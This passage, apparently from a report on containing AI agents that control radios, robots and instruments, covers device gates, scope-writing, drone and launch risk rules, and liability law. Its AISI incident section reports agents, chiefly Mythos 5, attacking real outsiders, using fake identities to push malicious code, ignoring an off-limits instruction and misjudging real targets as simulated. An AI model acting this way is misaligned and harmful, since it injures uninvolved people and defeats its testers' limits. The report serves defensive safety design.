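Any changes the agent proposes to a policy also have to be checked. The researchers asked the models for 24 changes, 12 that made a policy stricter and 12 that relaxed it for convenience. The models wrote all 24. A second program compared the old and new rules, accepted the 12 stricter versions and rejected the 12 looser ones, which would have needed the owner's approval. This check works only if the agent cannot edit the policy file directly, so the file and both programs should be on a computer the agent cannot write to.

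### Thea's check before a robot moves

Thea, the system that Wang and colleagues built for running robots through tool calls, takes a new sensor reading immediately before the robot's base moves. Each tool call passes through hooks, which are pieces of fixed code that the model cannot skip or talk its way past. The most important one for safety works like this:

1. Before the model chooses an action, Thea gives it the distances to the nearest obstacles in front, behind, to the left and to the right. A laser rangefinder measures them.
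2. The model requests a movement.
3. The hook takes a fresh reading, because something may have moved while the model was deciding.
4. If there is no safe direction, the hook blocks navigation. If the model has asked for a straight movement that is longer than the free space, the hook shortens it.

Suppose the model issues a command to drive two metres forward, but someone has since put a chair 1.2 metres away. The hook shortens the drive so that the robot approaches the chair without hitting it. This works well because a shorter drive still makes progress. A gate for a liquid handler should instead refuse the command, because dispensing half a dose would change the experiment.

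The filter covers only the base, so it does not limit what the arm does or how hard the gripper squeezes. Wang and colleagues leave force limits and safety around people for later work. Someone can step into the robot's path just after the reading, so the robot still needs a protective stop that reacts while it is moving.

Thea's retries create a different need for a gate. After each attempt to manipulate an object, the system judges whether it worked and lets the model try again if it did not. Suppose 85% of attempts succeed and the judgement is right 90% of the time. By the paper's formula, 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 22% of attempts are judged to have failed. Almost two-fifths of those actually succeeded, so the robot would repeat something it had already done. Repeating an action is harmless when the robot is picking up a cup, but not when it is adding acid to a flask. Thea stops after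 a set number of failures, and a device gate could also refuse an identical command until a separate sensor confirms that the previous one had no effect.

### Airlock's smart-home trial

A gate that examines one command at a time can also miss a mistake that spreads between agents. One agent may write a wrong entry in a shared calendar, and another may act on it without exceeding its own permissions. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which agents have read which data. When an alert identifies a faulty entry, the system traces every agent that used it and holds the device commands that depend on it.

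In the main trial, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, controlling real lamps and posting announcements. In every run where the researchers corrupted a booking, the model that read it accepted it. In the Qwen runs without containment, the agents issued 44 wrong lamp commands and 16 wrong announcements after the alert. With Airlock, none went through after the alert, whichever model the agents used.

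The trial consisted of 161 runs with six combinations of models. Airlock held 704 lamp commands, and none of them reached a lamp. The home-automation system's own records showed 1,870 lamp state changes, all matching commands the gate had allowed. This is good evidence that the agents had no other route to the lamps, as complete mediation requires.

The result is weaker evidence about harm before the alert. Airlock depends on something else to notice the fault and identify where it began. In a separate test, the alert came 15 seconds after an assistant had started to use a faulty schedule. By then, a typical run had sent seven wrong lamp commands, and another 13 could still be stopped.

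Airlock can also fall behind. In tests with 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites, the central computer received records 52 to 91 seconds late. Across the tests with 16, 32 and 63 sites, wrong actions still occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock did correctly report that it could not confirm containment, and an operator could have responded by cutting the devices' power.

A check can stop everything that used the faulty data or only the dangerous outputs. When the main plan had a fault, stopping everything left all six of a user's questions to the assistant unanswered. Stopping only the dangerous outputs blocked the lamps and announcements but still let the assistant answer five of the questions correctly. For a transmitter or a robot, it makes sense to stop the physical output immediately and decide afterwards which of the agent's other work can continue.

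### A device gate in pseudocode

The following gate is for a radio in a shielded room. It uses the command, the radio's state and location, and readings from an independent sensor unit, which has a switch on the door and a receiver outside the room.

```
gate(command, device, location, sensor):
    if any value is missing, malformed,
       dated in the future or over 1 second old:
        refuse

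    eirp = command.power_dBm + device.antenna_gain_dB

    allow only if all of these are true:
        868.0 <= command.frequency_MHz <= 868.6
        eirp <= 3
        0 < command.seconds <= 5
        device.seconds_used_this_hour
            + command.seconds <= 36
        location.room == "shielded room 2"
        sensor.door == "closed"
        sensor.level_outside_dBm <= -90

    otherwise refuse
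```

Suppose the agent asks to transmit at 0 dBm for five seconds through an antenna with 2 dB of gain. The EIRP is 2 dBm, so the power is acceptable. If somebody fits an antenna with 6 dB of gain and updates the device's record, the gate refuses the same request. The gate cannot detect the new antenna if nobody updates the record.

The outside receiver measures the signal level on the requested frequency. A high reading may mean that a neighbour is using the frequency or that an earlier transmission is leaking out. The gate should block the request in either case, so it does not need to distinguish between them.

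The rules list the conditions for allowing a command rather than for refusing it, which matters when a sensor fails. A faulty sensor may return the special value "not a number", and in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. A rule that refuses a command if the level is above -90 would therefore allow it, whereas a rule that allows the command only if the level is at most -90 would refuse it. The first check in the gate should already catch the bad value, but writing the later rule safely as well takes no extra effort.

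The gate decides before transmission starts, and somebody may open the door a second later. The gate therefore does not replace the door switch and timer that cut the transmitter's power directly.

### Agents that learn to avoid side effects

A gate enforces rules that somebody wrote in advance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying to maximise a numerical reward, have looked for ways to discourage harm that nobody listed. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty for side effects:

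*R*′ = *R* − *λD*

Here *R* is the reward for the task, *D* measures how much the agent has changed the world, and *λ* sets how much that change counts. The agent ignores the penalty if *λ* is too small and may do nothing if *λ* is too large.

Defining *D* is the difficult part. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which compares the situations the agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase gets a large penalty because no later action can restore it, while moving a chair gets a small one because the agent can move it back.

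Turner and colleagues developed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent several extra goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

In this formula, *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent expects to do at extra goal *i*, *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals don't have to describe anything people value. Randomly chosen ones reduced side effects in simple simulated worlds, because an action that destroys something tends to affect many possible goals.

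Both measures are based on the agent's own options, so they are a poor fit for radio interference. An agent that blocks a channel for one minute and then stops can still do everything it could do before. The penalty is close to zero, even if a neighbour's alarm signal failed to arrive during that minute. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) comes closer to what bystanders need. Its agent also receives credit for how well others can pursue their own goals after it has acted, but to calculate this it needs some idea of who the others are and what they might want to do.

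Researchers have tested these methods mainly in small simulations. An operator who buys access to a finished language model usually can't change the reward it was trained on, but could still use the idea in a gate. For instance, the gate could estimate how many nearby devices a command would disconnect and refuse the command if that number is above a limit.

### How DARPA scored radios that shared a band

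The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran until 2019, gave teams a direct incentive to build radios that took other users into account. The teams built radio networks that selected their frequencies automatically. In each match, several networks shared a band inside a large emulator that imitated the signal paths between their antennas.

Each network earned points by delivering its assigned traffic, such as voice or video, with sufficient quality. In the later rounds, the final score also depended on the weakest network in the match:

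scoreᵢ = *p*ᵢ if every network has at least *θ* points, and otherwise the lowest *p* in the match

Here *p*ᵢ is the number of points that network *i* earned and *θ* is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and three networks earn 80, 70 and 20 points. All three receive a score of 20. If the strongest network helps a competitor by giving up some of its frequencies, and the results change to 65, 60 and 50, its score rises from 20 to 65.

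This scoring penalised networks for crowding out a neighbour. The networks could also exchange information about their frequencies and performance, so a strong network could detect that a weaker one was performing poorly. Once every network had passed the threshold, helping earned no further reward.

The method protects only those whose results enter the calculation. These were mostly other contestants, although some matches included an existing radio system that the teams had to protect. The method would not protect a neighbour's baby monitor, because the monitor does not report its performance to anyone. An operator could partly make up for this by placing a test receiver in the corridor and having the gate lower the agent's power whenever that receiver's connection gets worse. The receiver would represent neighbours with similar equipment in a similar place.

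### What a gate cannot catch

Permitted commands can cause harm in combination. Suppose an operator reuses the frequency rule from the pseudocode for two radios in an open workshop, each with its own gate. One transmits at 868.0 MHz and the other at 868.6 MHz, and the rule permits both frequencies. If the radios are close together, their signals can mix in the amplifiers and produce a weaker signal at 2 × 868.6 − 868.0 = 869.2 MHz. That is the edge of a narrow band that European countries set aside for social alarms, such as the pendants elderly people use to call for help.

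Time limits have the same weakness. Ten radios that may each transmit for 36 seconds an hour can together occupy a channel for a tenth of the time. A shared gate can limit their combined airtime or allow only one to transmit at a time. But it can do this only for combinations that somebody has thought of, and it has no information about other people's radios.

Wrong sensor data can make a dangerous situation look unusually safe. If the antenna falls off the receiver outside the shielded room, the receiver reports a very low signal level. The number is recent and has the right format, so the gate accepts it. The operator can guard against this by running a small test transmitter on another frequency, which the receiver should always detect. If the test signal disappears, the gate should refuse every command.

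Deliberate deception is harder to detect. Zhan and colleagues note in the Auto-Policy study that a stolen phone near the door or a replayed camera recording would satisfy their rules about the resident's presence. Their gate would also accept a valid permission from a main agent that an attacker had taken over. A second sensor of a different type makes deception harder, provided no single fault or attacker can affect both.

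A gate also cannot respond to people its sensors do not detect. The receiver in the pseudocode can detect a neighbour who is transmitting, but many radios, such as pagers and satellite navigation receivers, only receive. They give off almost no signal, so a frequency can seem unused while someone depends on it. Similarly, a robot's laser scanner cannot detect someone behind a door who is about to open it. Adding sensors reduces these gaps but does not close them, so the gate's fixed limits should be low enough to be safe when an undetected person is present.

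## Writing a scope that covers people outside the test

A device gate can only enforce limits that somebody has chosen. Those limits belong in the scope, the written and enforced statement of what an agent may act on, where, when and how strongly. Security testers have long written scopes, but these usually leave out bystanders.

### What an ordinary test scope lists

Before a penetration test, the client gives the testers a list of systems they may attack, usually network addresses, domain names and applications. The client confirms that it owns these systems or has the owner's permission, because attacking them without permission would usually be a crime. The rules of engagement typically give the testing hours, an emergency telephone number and the techniques the client forbids, such as overloading a server or deceiving staff.

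This works well on a wired network, where testers and firewalls can check each packet's address against the list. If a system is rented, the cloud provider may also have to agree, but the testers can find out who the provider is and ask.

For a radio test, a scope entry such as "the access point in meeting room 2" names the target but does not limit who else receives the signal. The client can agree to lose its own Wi-Fi for an hour, but it cannot consent for neighbours such as the dentist downstairs. The landlord's permission to run a test in the building does not cover the dentist's patients either.

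An operator could ask the neighbours for consent. European drone rules, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), count someone as an "involved person" only if they take part in the operation or are fully aware of it, understand the risks and have accepted them. The operator has to explain the risks to them and train them in the emergency procedures. An email to all tenants or a notice in the lift does not meet this standard, although it may help a neighbour reschedule an important call.

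A physical scope therefore needs a boundary, and a limit on the effect beyond it:

*I*(*x*, *t*) ≤ *θ* for every place *x* outside the boundary and every time *t*

For a Wi-Fi test, *I* is the signal strength and *θ* might be -90 dBm. For a robot arm, *I* is the force on a person and *θ* is zero. For fumes, *I* is the concentration in the air, and the limit must hold while the instrument runs and after it stops. An operator can check these limits without knowing who is on the other side of the boundary.

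### Limits in the instructions and limits in the network

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

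AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

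In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub and picked a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the challenge. It submitted malicious code, then used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), a suspicious outsider also tested the code, and the agent briefly had access to that person's isolated test environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it credits this partly to the vigilance of people who had never agreed to take part.

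The testers had set the agents' limits in three different ways:

| Limit | How the testers set it | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of AISI's other internal systems | Isolated virtual machines | None tried to break out |
| Leave real people and organisations alone | No explicit instruction and no technical barrier | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Stay off part of the simulated network | Instructions only | Mythos 5 tried to attack it in 7 of 10 runs |

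The last row comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which reports AISI's later analysis. In some runs, a configuration error had put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Those ten runs were counted separately from the ten in the row above.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. That fits the attacks on outsiders, since the agents had no list of forbidden online actions, but not the off-limits network, which the instructions did forbid. Ten runs are a small sample, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour. But an operator can easily set such a task by mistake for an agent with a transmitter, for example by requiring a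 connection that the permitted power is too low to make.

An instruction can also give an agent false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in the misconfigured tests described earlier, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. Telling an agent that its radio is in a shielded room creates the same danger if the door is open.

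Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but only if the model recognised that the people affected were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An agent with a radio could similarly decide that every network on its list is test equipment. In a post on the investigation, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

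The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. No system had monitored the test itself as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents at several organisations had this lack of monitoring in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

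### How drone rules divide up the space

Drone operators have had to plan for uninvolved people for longer, because an out-of-control drone can fall on anyone. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS published version 2.5 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted it in 2025. Version 2.5 aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground.

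SORA divides the surroundings into zones. Suppose a drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second inspects a factory roof:

| Zone | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Where the operator plans to fly | The factory site, up to 50 m high |
| Contingency volume | Where the crew corrects a problem | The next 20 m sideways and 10 m up |
| Ground risk buffer | Where the drone should come down if it leaves both | The next 60 m on the ground |
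| Adjacent ground area | Where it might crash if it flies away | Up to 5 km from the contingency volume |

The flight geography and the contingency volume together make up the operational volume. If the drone enters the contingency volume, the crew has to bring it back or land it. If it leaves the operational volume, the crew or an automatic system has to end the flight immediately.

A simple rule is to make the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, which here is 60 metres. The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. This drone would cover only 2.7 kilometres in that time, so its adjacent area extends 5 kilometres. SORA uses the highest population density in the inner zones, but the average in the adjacent area because nobody can predict the direction of a fly-away.

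The operator then works out how reliably the drone has to stay inside, expressed as one of three containment levels. The level depends on the drone's size and speed, the number of people nearby and the operation's SAIL, a grade from I to VI for how much assurance is needed that the operation will stay under control.

| Containment level | Probability of leaving the operational volume, per flight hour | Leaving the buffer | Proof |
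|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 1 in 1,000 | No specific design requirement | A declaration, backed by basic checks |
| Medium | Below 1 in 1,000 | No single failure may cause it | Tests, analysis or other evidence |
| High | Below 1 in 10,000 | No single failure may cause it | Verification by the authorities |

A designer may show that certain single failures cannot take the drone out of the operational volume, rather than calculate the probabilities. In EASA's example, a 2.5-metre grade III drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second needs only low containment over mostly rural and suburban land. It would need medium containment if 60,000 people gathered outdoors within a kilometre.

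Medium and high containment suit agents well because these levels of containment do not rely on the ordinary flight controls. EASA suggests a tether or a separate system that ends the flight. Similarly, a shielded box contains a radio's signal and a fence contains a robot without relying on the device's own controls.

SORA also shows how much testing it takes to prove that a system is reliable. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). Setting this to 5% gives

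*λ* ≈ 3 / *t*

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 hours, an operator needs 3,000 hours without one, or 125 days of continuous running. An afternoon in which an agent handles a transmitter properly is very little evidence of that reliability. EASA asks for the same 3,000 hours when a designer wants to prove grade III reliability by testing.

The method is incomplete for other uses because it counts only deaths and leaves out privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and long-lasting toxic emissions. A transmitter that cut off fifty phone calls would get a perfect score. The method also suits a drone, which is in one place at a time, better than a radio signal, which fills its whole region at once.

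The zones still have equivalents for radio. For a radio in a shielded box, the inside of the box is the flight geography. The metre of room around it, where a receiver monitors for leaks, is the contingency volume. The rest of the operator's premises is the buffer, and the offices the signal would reach if the lid were open are the adjacent area. EASA tells operators not to add unused areas to the operational volume just to change the make-up of the adjacent area. Likewise, an operator should not include an empty car park just to make a crowded building look less crowded on average.

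### A risk budget for the public

US rules for rocket launches approach the problem from the other end, by setting how much risk the public may bear. The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or one in ten thousand. An older launch rule, which LegalFix reproduces, sets the same figure. The expected number is the sum of every person's probability of becoming a casualty:

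*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of failing over a town, and if it fails, its debris would injure 0.005 people on average. The expected number of injuries is 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which is half the limit of 0.0001. Falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects all count towards the same total.

A second limit caps the risk to any one member of the public at a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per launch. Without it, an operator could stay within the collective limit while placing nearly all the risk on a single farmhouse. A hundred people at the individual limit would together reach the collective limit. Workers on neighbouring operations at the launch site have somewhat looser limits. In an office, the comparable group is the operator's colleagues who work nearby but have no part in the test.

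Both limits apply to each launch, which works because launches are expensive and fairly rare, but an agent can repeat a test thousands of times. QuEra's agent tried about 12,500 settings on its laser. If each attempt had carried the maximum risk allowed for a launch, the total would have been 1.25 expected casualties. A risk limit for an agent therefore has to cover a whole series of tests, or a month's work.

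For most radio tests, an operator could limit the expected number of outsiders who lose a connection, since casualties are also the wrong unit for these tests. Medical devices and alarms could have a separate, much lower limit. Any such limit is a judgement, and no regulator has set one, but writing it down lets other people object to it.

Two other launch rules are worth copying. The safety system must abort a flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit, or if the tracking data are invalid and further flight might cross one. Every launch also needs a safety official who can independently check all the operator's safety work, and the mission director must address all of that official's concerns. A laboratory could similarly have someone who does not need the test results approve its scope.

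### The fields of a physical scope

These precedents and AISI's experience suggest eight fields. The first three limit the device, and the rest deal with the people around it and how to stop.

| Field | What the operator writes down | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted output | Maximum power, speed, force, temperature or quantity, and the permitted frequencies, tools or materials | Launches whose vehicle lacks the energy to leave the hazard area |
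| Region | The boundary, the highest level allowed beyond it, and the calculation | SORA's zones |
| Time | Permitted hours, the longest single action and the total for all repeats | Rules of engagement |
| People within reach | How many people and what sensitive equipment the effect could reach, both normally and if containment fails | SORA's population densities |
| Notice or consent | Who has agreed and whom the operator has only informed | SORA's involved persons |
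| Independent monitoring | A sensor outside the agent's control that measures the effect at the boundary | The live monitoring that AISI lacked |
| Outside stop contact | Who can cut the power, and the number outsiders should call | US experimental radio licences |
| Conditions for halting | Events that stop the device, including the loss of monitoring data | Launch abort rules |

The region needs the most precision. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) asks drone operators for the coordinates and vertical extent of their flight and contingency volumes, and for how they worked out the size of those volumes and of the buffer. A scope that describes the region only as "the lab" leaves out the floor above.

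Each field also needs something to enforce it. A device gate can check the output and the time, an enclosure can keep the effects within the region, and a sensor can trigger the halt. Only a person can count the neighbours or ask for their consent. For those fields, the gate can keep the device from starting until a named person has confirmed the entries that day.

### A Wi-Fi test in a shared office building

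Suppose a company rents half of the third floor of a five-storey office building. It wants an agent to test whether forged deauthentication frames can disconnect its laptops. Each floor measures 60 by 20 metres and has about 100 people. The test desk is in the middle of the floor, beside the partition between the company and its neighbour.

With an EIRP of 20 dBm and the earlier assumptions about office walls and floors, the signal reaches about 100 metres on the same floor, 39 metres one floor away and 16 metres two floors away. It covers the 50 people in the other half of the third floor, all 200 on the second and fourth floors, and about 85 on the first and fifth. That is roughly 335 people outside the test, not counting visitors or people in the street.

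If their networks are spread evenly over three channels, about 112 of them share the channel used for the test. A correctly addressed frame should disconnect only the company's laptops, but a flood of frames could keep the channel too busy for the others to use.

The company has five options:

| Option | Outsiders within reach | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit in the open at 20 dBm | About 335 | The laptops in their normal surroundings |
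| Transmit in the open at 0 dBm | About 95 | The same, at short range |
| Connect the radios by cable | Almost none, if the radios are also shielded | Only devices with antenna sockets |
| Use a shielded box | None while the lid is closed | Laptops and a spare access point |
| Do not transmit | None | The security settings |

The company should start by listening without transmitting. Access points regularly broadcast whether they support or require protected management frames (PMF), so a receiver can pick up the setting. If PMF is off, the company knows without a test that its laptops are vulnerable, and it can turn PMF on. A test is still worthwhile afterwards, because Schepers and colleagues found flaws in devices that had the protection.

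Lowering the power alone does not solve the problem, because keeping the signal within five metres would require an EIRP of about -25 dBm (0.003 milliwatts), which few ordinary Wi-Fi adapters allow. Cabling is unsuitable because the laptops have built-in antennas.

The best choice is a shielded box combined with low power. Suppose the company measures the closed box and finds that it weakens signals by 80 dB. A transmission at 0 dBm then arrives one metre outside at 0 - 40 - 80 = -120 dBm, a thousandth of what a Wi-Fi receiver needs. Inside the box, the laptops still get a strong signal because they are less than a metre away. The company fills in the scope as follows:

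| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted output | Deauthentication frames between one listed access point and two listed laptops, channel 6, EIRP of at most 0 dBm |
| Region | Inside the box, with no readable test frame one metre outside it |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:00, at most 60 bursts of up to five seconds |
| People within reach | No outsiders with the lid closed, about 95 with it open, of whom about 32 use the same channel |
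| Notice or consent | The company owns all the test devices. The building manager and the other tenants receive a notice with a telephone number. |
| Independent monitoring | A switch on the lid, and a receiver one metre away on a computer the agent cannot reach |
| Outside stop contact | An engineer beside the box with a power switch, and a deputy who answers the telephone |
| Conditions for halting | The lid opens, the receiver picks up a test frame or stops working, somebody reports a problem, or the time runs out |

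The outside receiver should listen for the test devices' addresses. Measuring the overall signal level would not work here, because the neighbours' Wi-Fi would trigger the halt all day. After any halt, the engineer has to find the cause before turning the power back on.

During the day, the stop contact is awake and the neighbours can report a problem while the test is still running. With a closed box, the number of people nearby makes little difference, so testing at night is not much more considerate.

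A five-second burst is ample, because Carbajal and Akbarfam's unprotected clients disconnected after about 0.3 seconds. The test uses 60 bursts because, if a laptop stays connected through all of them, the company can be 95% confident that such a burst disconnects it less than about 5% of the time.

The company can also estimate what its safeguards achieve. Suppose the lid, its switch and the other halts all fail together in one test in a thousand, and the signal then disturbs all 32 outsiders on the channel. The expected number of people disturbed is then about 0.03 per test, compared with up to 112 in the open at full power. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption that a few trials can't confirm. If the company opened the lid 30 times and the power went off each time, that would only show that the switch fails less than about 10% of the time. The company therefore has to rely mainly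 on a simple design in which the switch cuts the power directly.

If the company has no suitable box, it can rent time in a shielded test laboratory or just check the settings. It should not run the flood in the open, even briefly.

### What changes for a robot arm or a chemical instrument

For a robot arm, the permitted output includes speed, force, tools and the heaviest load. The region is easier to draw than for a radio, because an arm has a fixed maximum length. SORA's zones fit quite well. The planned workspace is the flight geography, the space the arm needs to brake is the contingency volume, and the buffer is where a dropped or thrown object could land. An object that leaves the gripper horizontally at speed *v* and height *h* travels

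*d* = *v* √(2*h* / *g*)

before it hits the floor, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second and a height of 1.5 metres, this is about 1.1 metres. It may then roll or shatter, so a solid screen is better than a line on the floor.

The people within the machine's reach are mostly those who might walk in, such as cleaners, visitors and security guards. Controlling access matters more than getting consent, since a locked gate protects a cleaner who has never heard of the test. The monitor is a safety scanner or a gate switch, and it has to stop the machine before a person gets close enough to be hurt. Phoning a contact is far too slow to prevent an injury, but someone still has to be able to free a trapped person.

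For fumes, the scope should limit the total quantity of material as well as the rate at which the instrument uses it, because the exposure continues after a stop. In a closed room of volume *V*, evenly mixed vapour reaches a concentration *C* when a mass

*m* = *CV*

has evaporated. For acetone, the workplace limit given earlier is about 2.4 grams per cubic metre. In a room of 150 cubic metres, 360 grams would reach it. If the agent has access to only 100 grams, the average concentration stays below a third of the limit even if the ventilation fails completely. The concentration near a spill can be much higher, and a more toxic substance would need a far smaller limit.

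The region also depends on where the air goes. The operator has to find the exhaust outlet, the building's air intakes and the nearest windows, and the scope may have to forbid work when the wind blows in certain directions. The halting procedure should close the supply but keep the fume hood running, because cutting all the power could trap the vapour in the room. The stop contact needs a way to warn people outside and reach the fire service. The launch rules are a better model than SORA because they cover toxic releases.

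### Whether such tests can still be realistic

Some testers will object that a scope this strict removes the conditions they want to study. AISI had a good reason to allow internet access, since a capable human attacker would have it too.

AISI's response suggests that the loss is manageable. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October, about two months after the incident, that most evaluation work could resume. This shows that the tests can continue, but not that they measure the same abilities as before. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

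How much realism a test loses depends on what it is meant to find out. A metal box around a laptop should not change whether the laptop accepts a forged frame. The company in the example would get better evidence from the box, because it could repeat the attack 60 times without bothering anyone. Testing coverage, such as whether the signal reaches the far end of the office, requires the real building but not forged frames or an agent. A person can walk around with a receiver while the access point sends its normal traffic.

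The objection is strongest when the test is of the agent's own behaviour. An agent that recognises a shielded room may be more careful than it would be elsewhere, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's investigation, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI could not rule out that they had simply recognised the test.

A tester can reduce this problem by setting up receivers in the shielded room to imitate neighbours' networks, with plausible names and ordinary traffic. The agent could then disturb them, and the tester could count how often it did. Some agents would still recognise that the networks were fake. Exposing real neighbours would not reliably solve this, because an agent can decide that real people are simulated, as Mythos 5 often did.

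A few tests need open air and high power. Distance can replace shielding for these, but the 20 dBm signal from the example reaches about three kilometres in free space. A company should run such a test only on a remote range and after notifying other radio users.

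## Who answers when a bystander is harmed

A company that tests its Wi-Fi in the open, instead of paying for a shielded box and an engineer to stand beside it, saves money but may cause dropped calls in the surrounding offices. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Liability law can make those who made the decision pay for some of the harm, though it works much better for an injury such as a broken wrist than for a dropped call.

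### Bargaining over interference

The standard example of an externality is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists used to follow Arthur Pigou in favouring making the factory's owner liable, taxing the smoke or banning factories from some districts. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed that these were generally the right answers.

The economist Ronald Coase developed much of his objection while writing about radio. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (Coase, 1959), he argued that preventing interference also harms someone. If one station drowns out another, silencing the first protects the second station's listeners but takes a programme away from the first station's, so regulators should ask which loss is greater. According to Essential Scholars (2023), an educational series on economists, the aim was to get the most value from the spectrum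 rather than to minimise interference. In an interview excerpted in Reason's *Happy 100th Birthday, Ronald Coase* (2010), Coase blamed the chaos of early broadcasting on poorly defined property rights. If the rights were clear, stations could trade them.

Suppose an agent's radio test is worth $500 to a laboratory but costs one neighbour $200 in lost work, and a shielded box that would prevent the interference costs $100. If the neighbour has the right to a quiet channel, the laboratory buys the box because it is cheaper than paying the neighbour $200. If the laboratory has the right to transmit, the neighbour can offer it $150 to use a box, which leaves both better off. The laboratory uses a box in either case, and the right only determines who pays for it.

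This result assumes that bargaining costs little. Coase gave bargaining costs far more attention in 1960, after other economists had challenged the earlier article, and they matter a great deal for bystanders. In the office building described earlier, about 112 outsiders shared the test channel. If each loses $5, they lose $560 in total, so a $100 box is worth buying. But if the laboratory has the right to transmit, somebody has to find the 112 people, explain the problem and collect the money, and each person does better by letting the others pay. If this takes $5 of each person's time, organising the deal costs as much as the interference, so nobody does it. If the outsiders have the right instead, the laboratory buys the box.

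Bystanders can't bargain if nobody can identify them in advance, or if they don't know what is disturbing them, like the conference visitors in Portland whose phones picked up a false date. Coase's idea has worked better among large, known users of the spectrum, such as mobile operators, which can negotiate with one another. The United States began selling radio licences in July 1994, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Coase*, by Hazlett, Porter and Smith.

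The older remedies don't require a bargain, though each has its own weakness. A tax suits small, frequent effects that somebody can measure, such as airtime on a busy channel, but the regulator has to estimate the harm, and the money doesn't necessarily reach the victims. A ban suits equipment with hardly any legitimate use, such as jammers. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm that actually occurs, however careful it was, so no regulator has to estimate anything beforehand. But somebody still has to trace the harm to the operator. If the harm is *H* and victims succeed in claiming for it with probability *q*, the operator expects to pay

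*qH*

With *H* at $10,000 and *q* at 10%, that is $1,000. An operator that considers only its own costs would not buy a $2,000 safeguard, even if it were certain to prevent the harm. Fines for interference can make up some of the difference, if the regulator finds out.

Coase's point about reciprocity still partly applies here, because a neighbour can sometimes prevent the harm more easily than the operator, for instance by turning on protected management frames in a router. But the neighbour has to know about the risk, and usually only the operator knows that a test is planned. That is a good reason to give the bystander a right to protection and make the operator pay for it. US radio rules often do the opposite for accidental interference between unlicensed devices.

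### A robot injures a passer-by

Suppose a hire company brings a robot to a shopping centre and lets an AI agent choose the robot's movements. The robot turns, kicks a passer-by and breaks her wrist. She could claim against the hire company, the shopping centre, the robot's maker or the agent's developer. She can't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

The details differ between countries, but she has three main legal routes:

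| Route | What she has to prove | Most likely defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury | Operator, venue |
| Strict liability | The activity is one for which the law imposes strict liability, and it caused her injury | Operator |
| Product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused her injury | Robot maker, agent developer |

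Only negligence requires her to show that somebody was careless. US lawyers often explain carelessness with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *PL*

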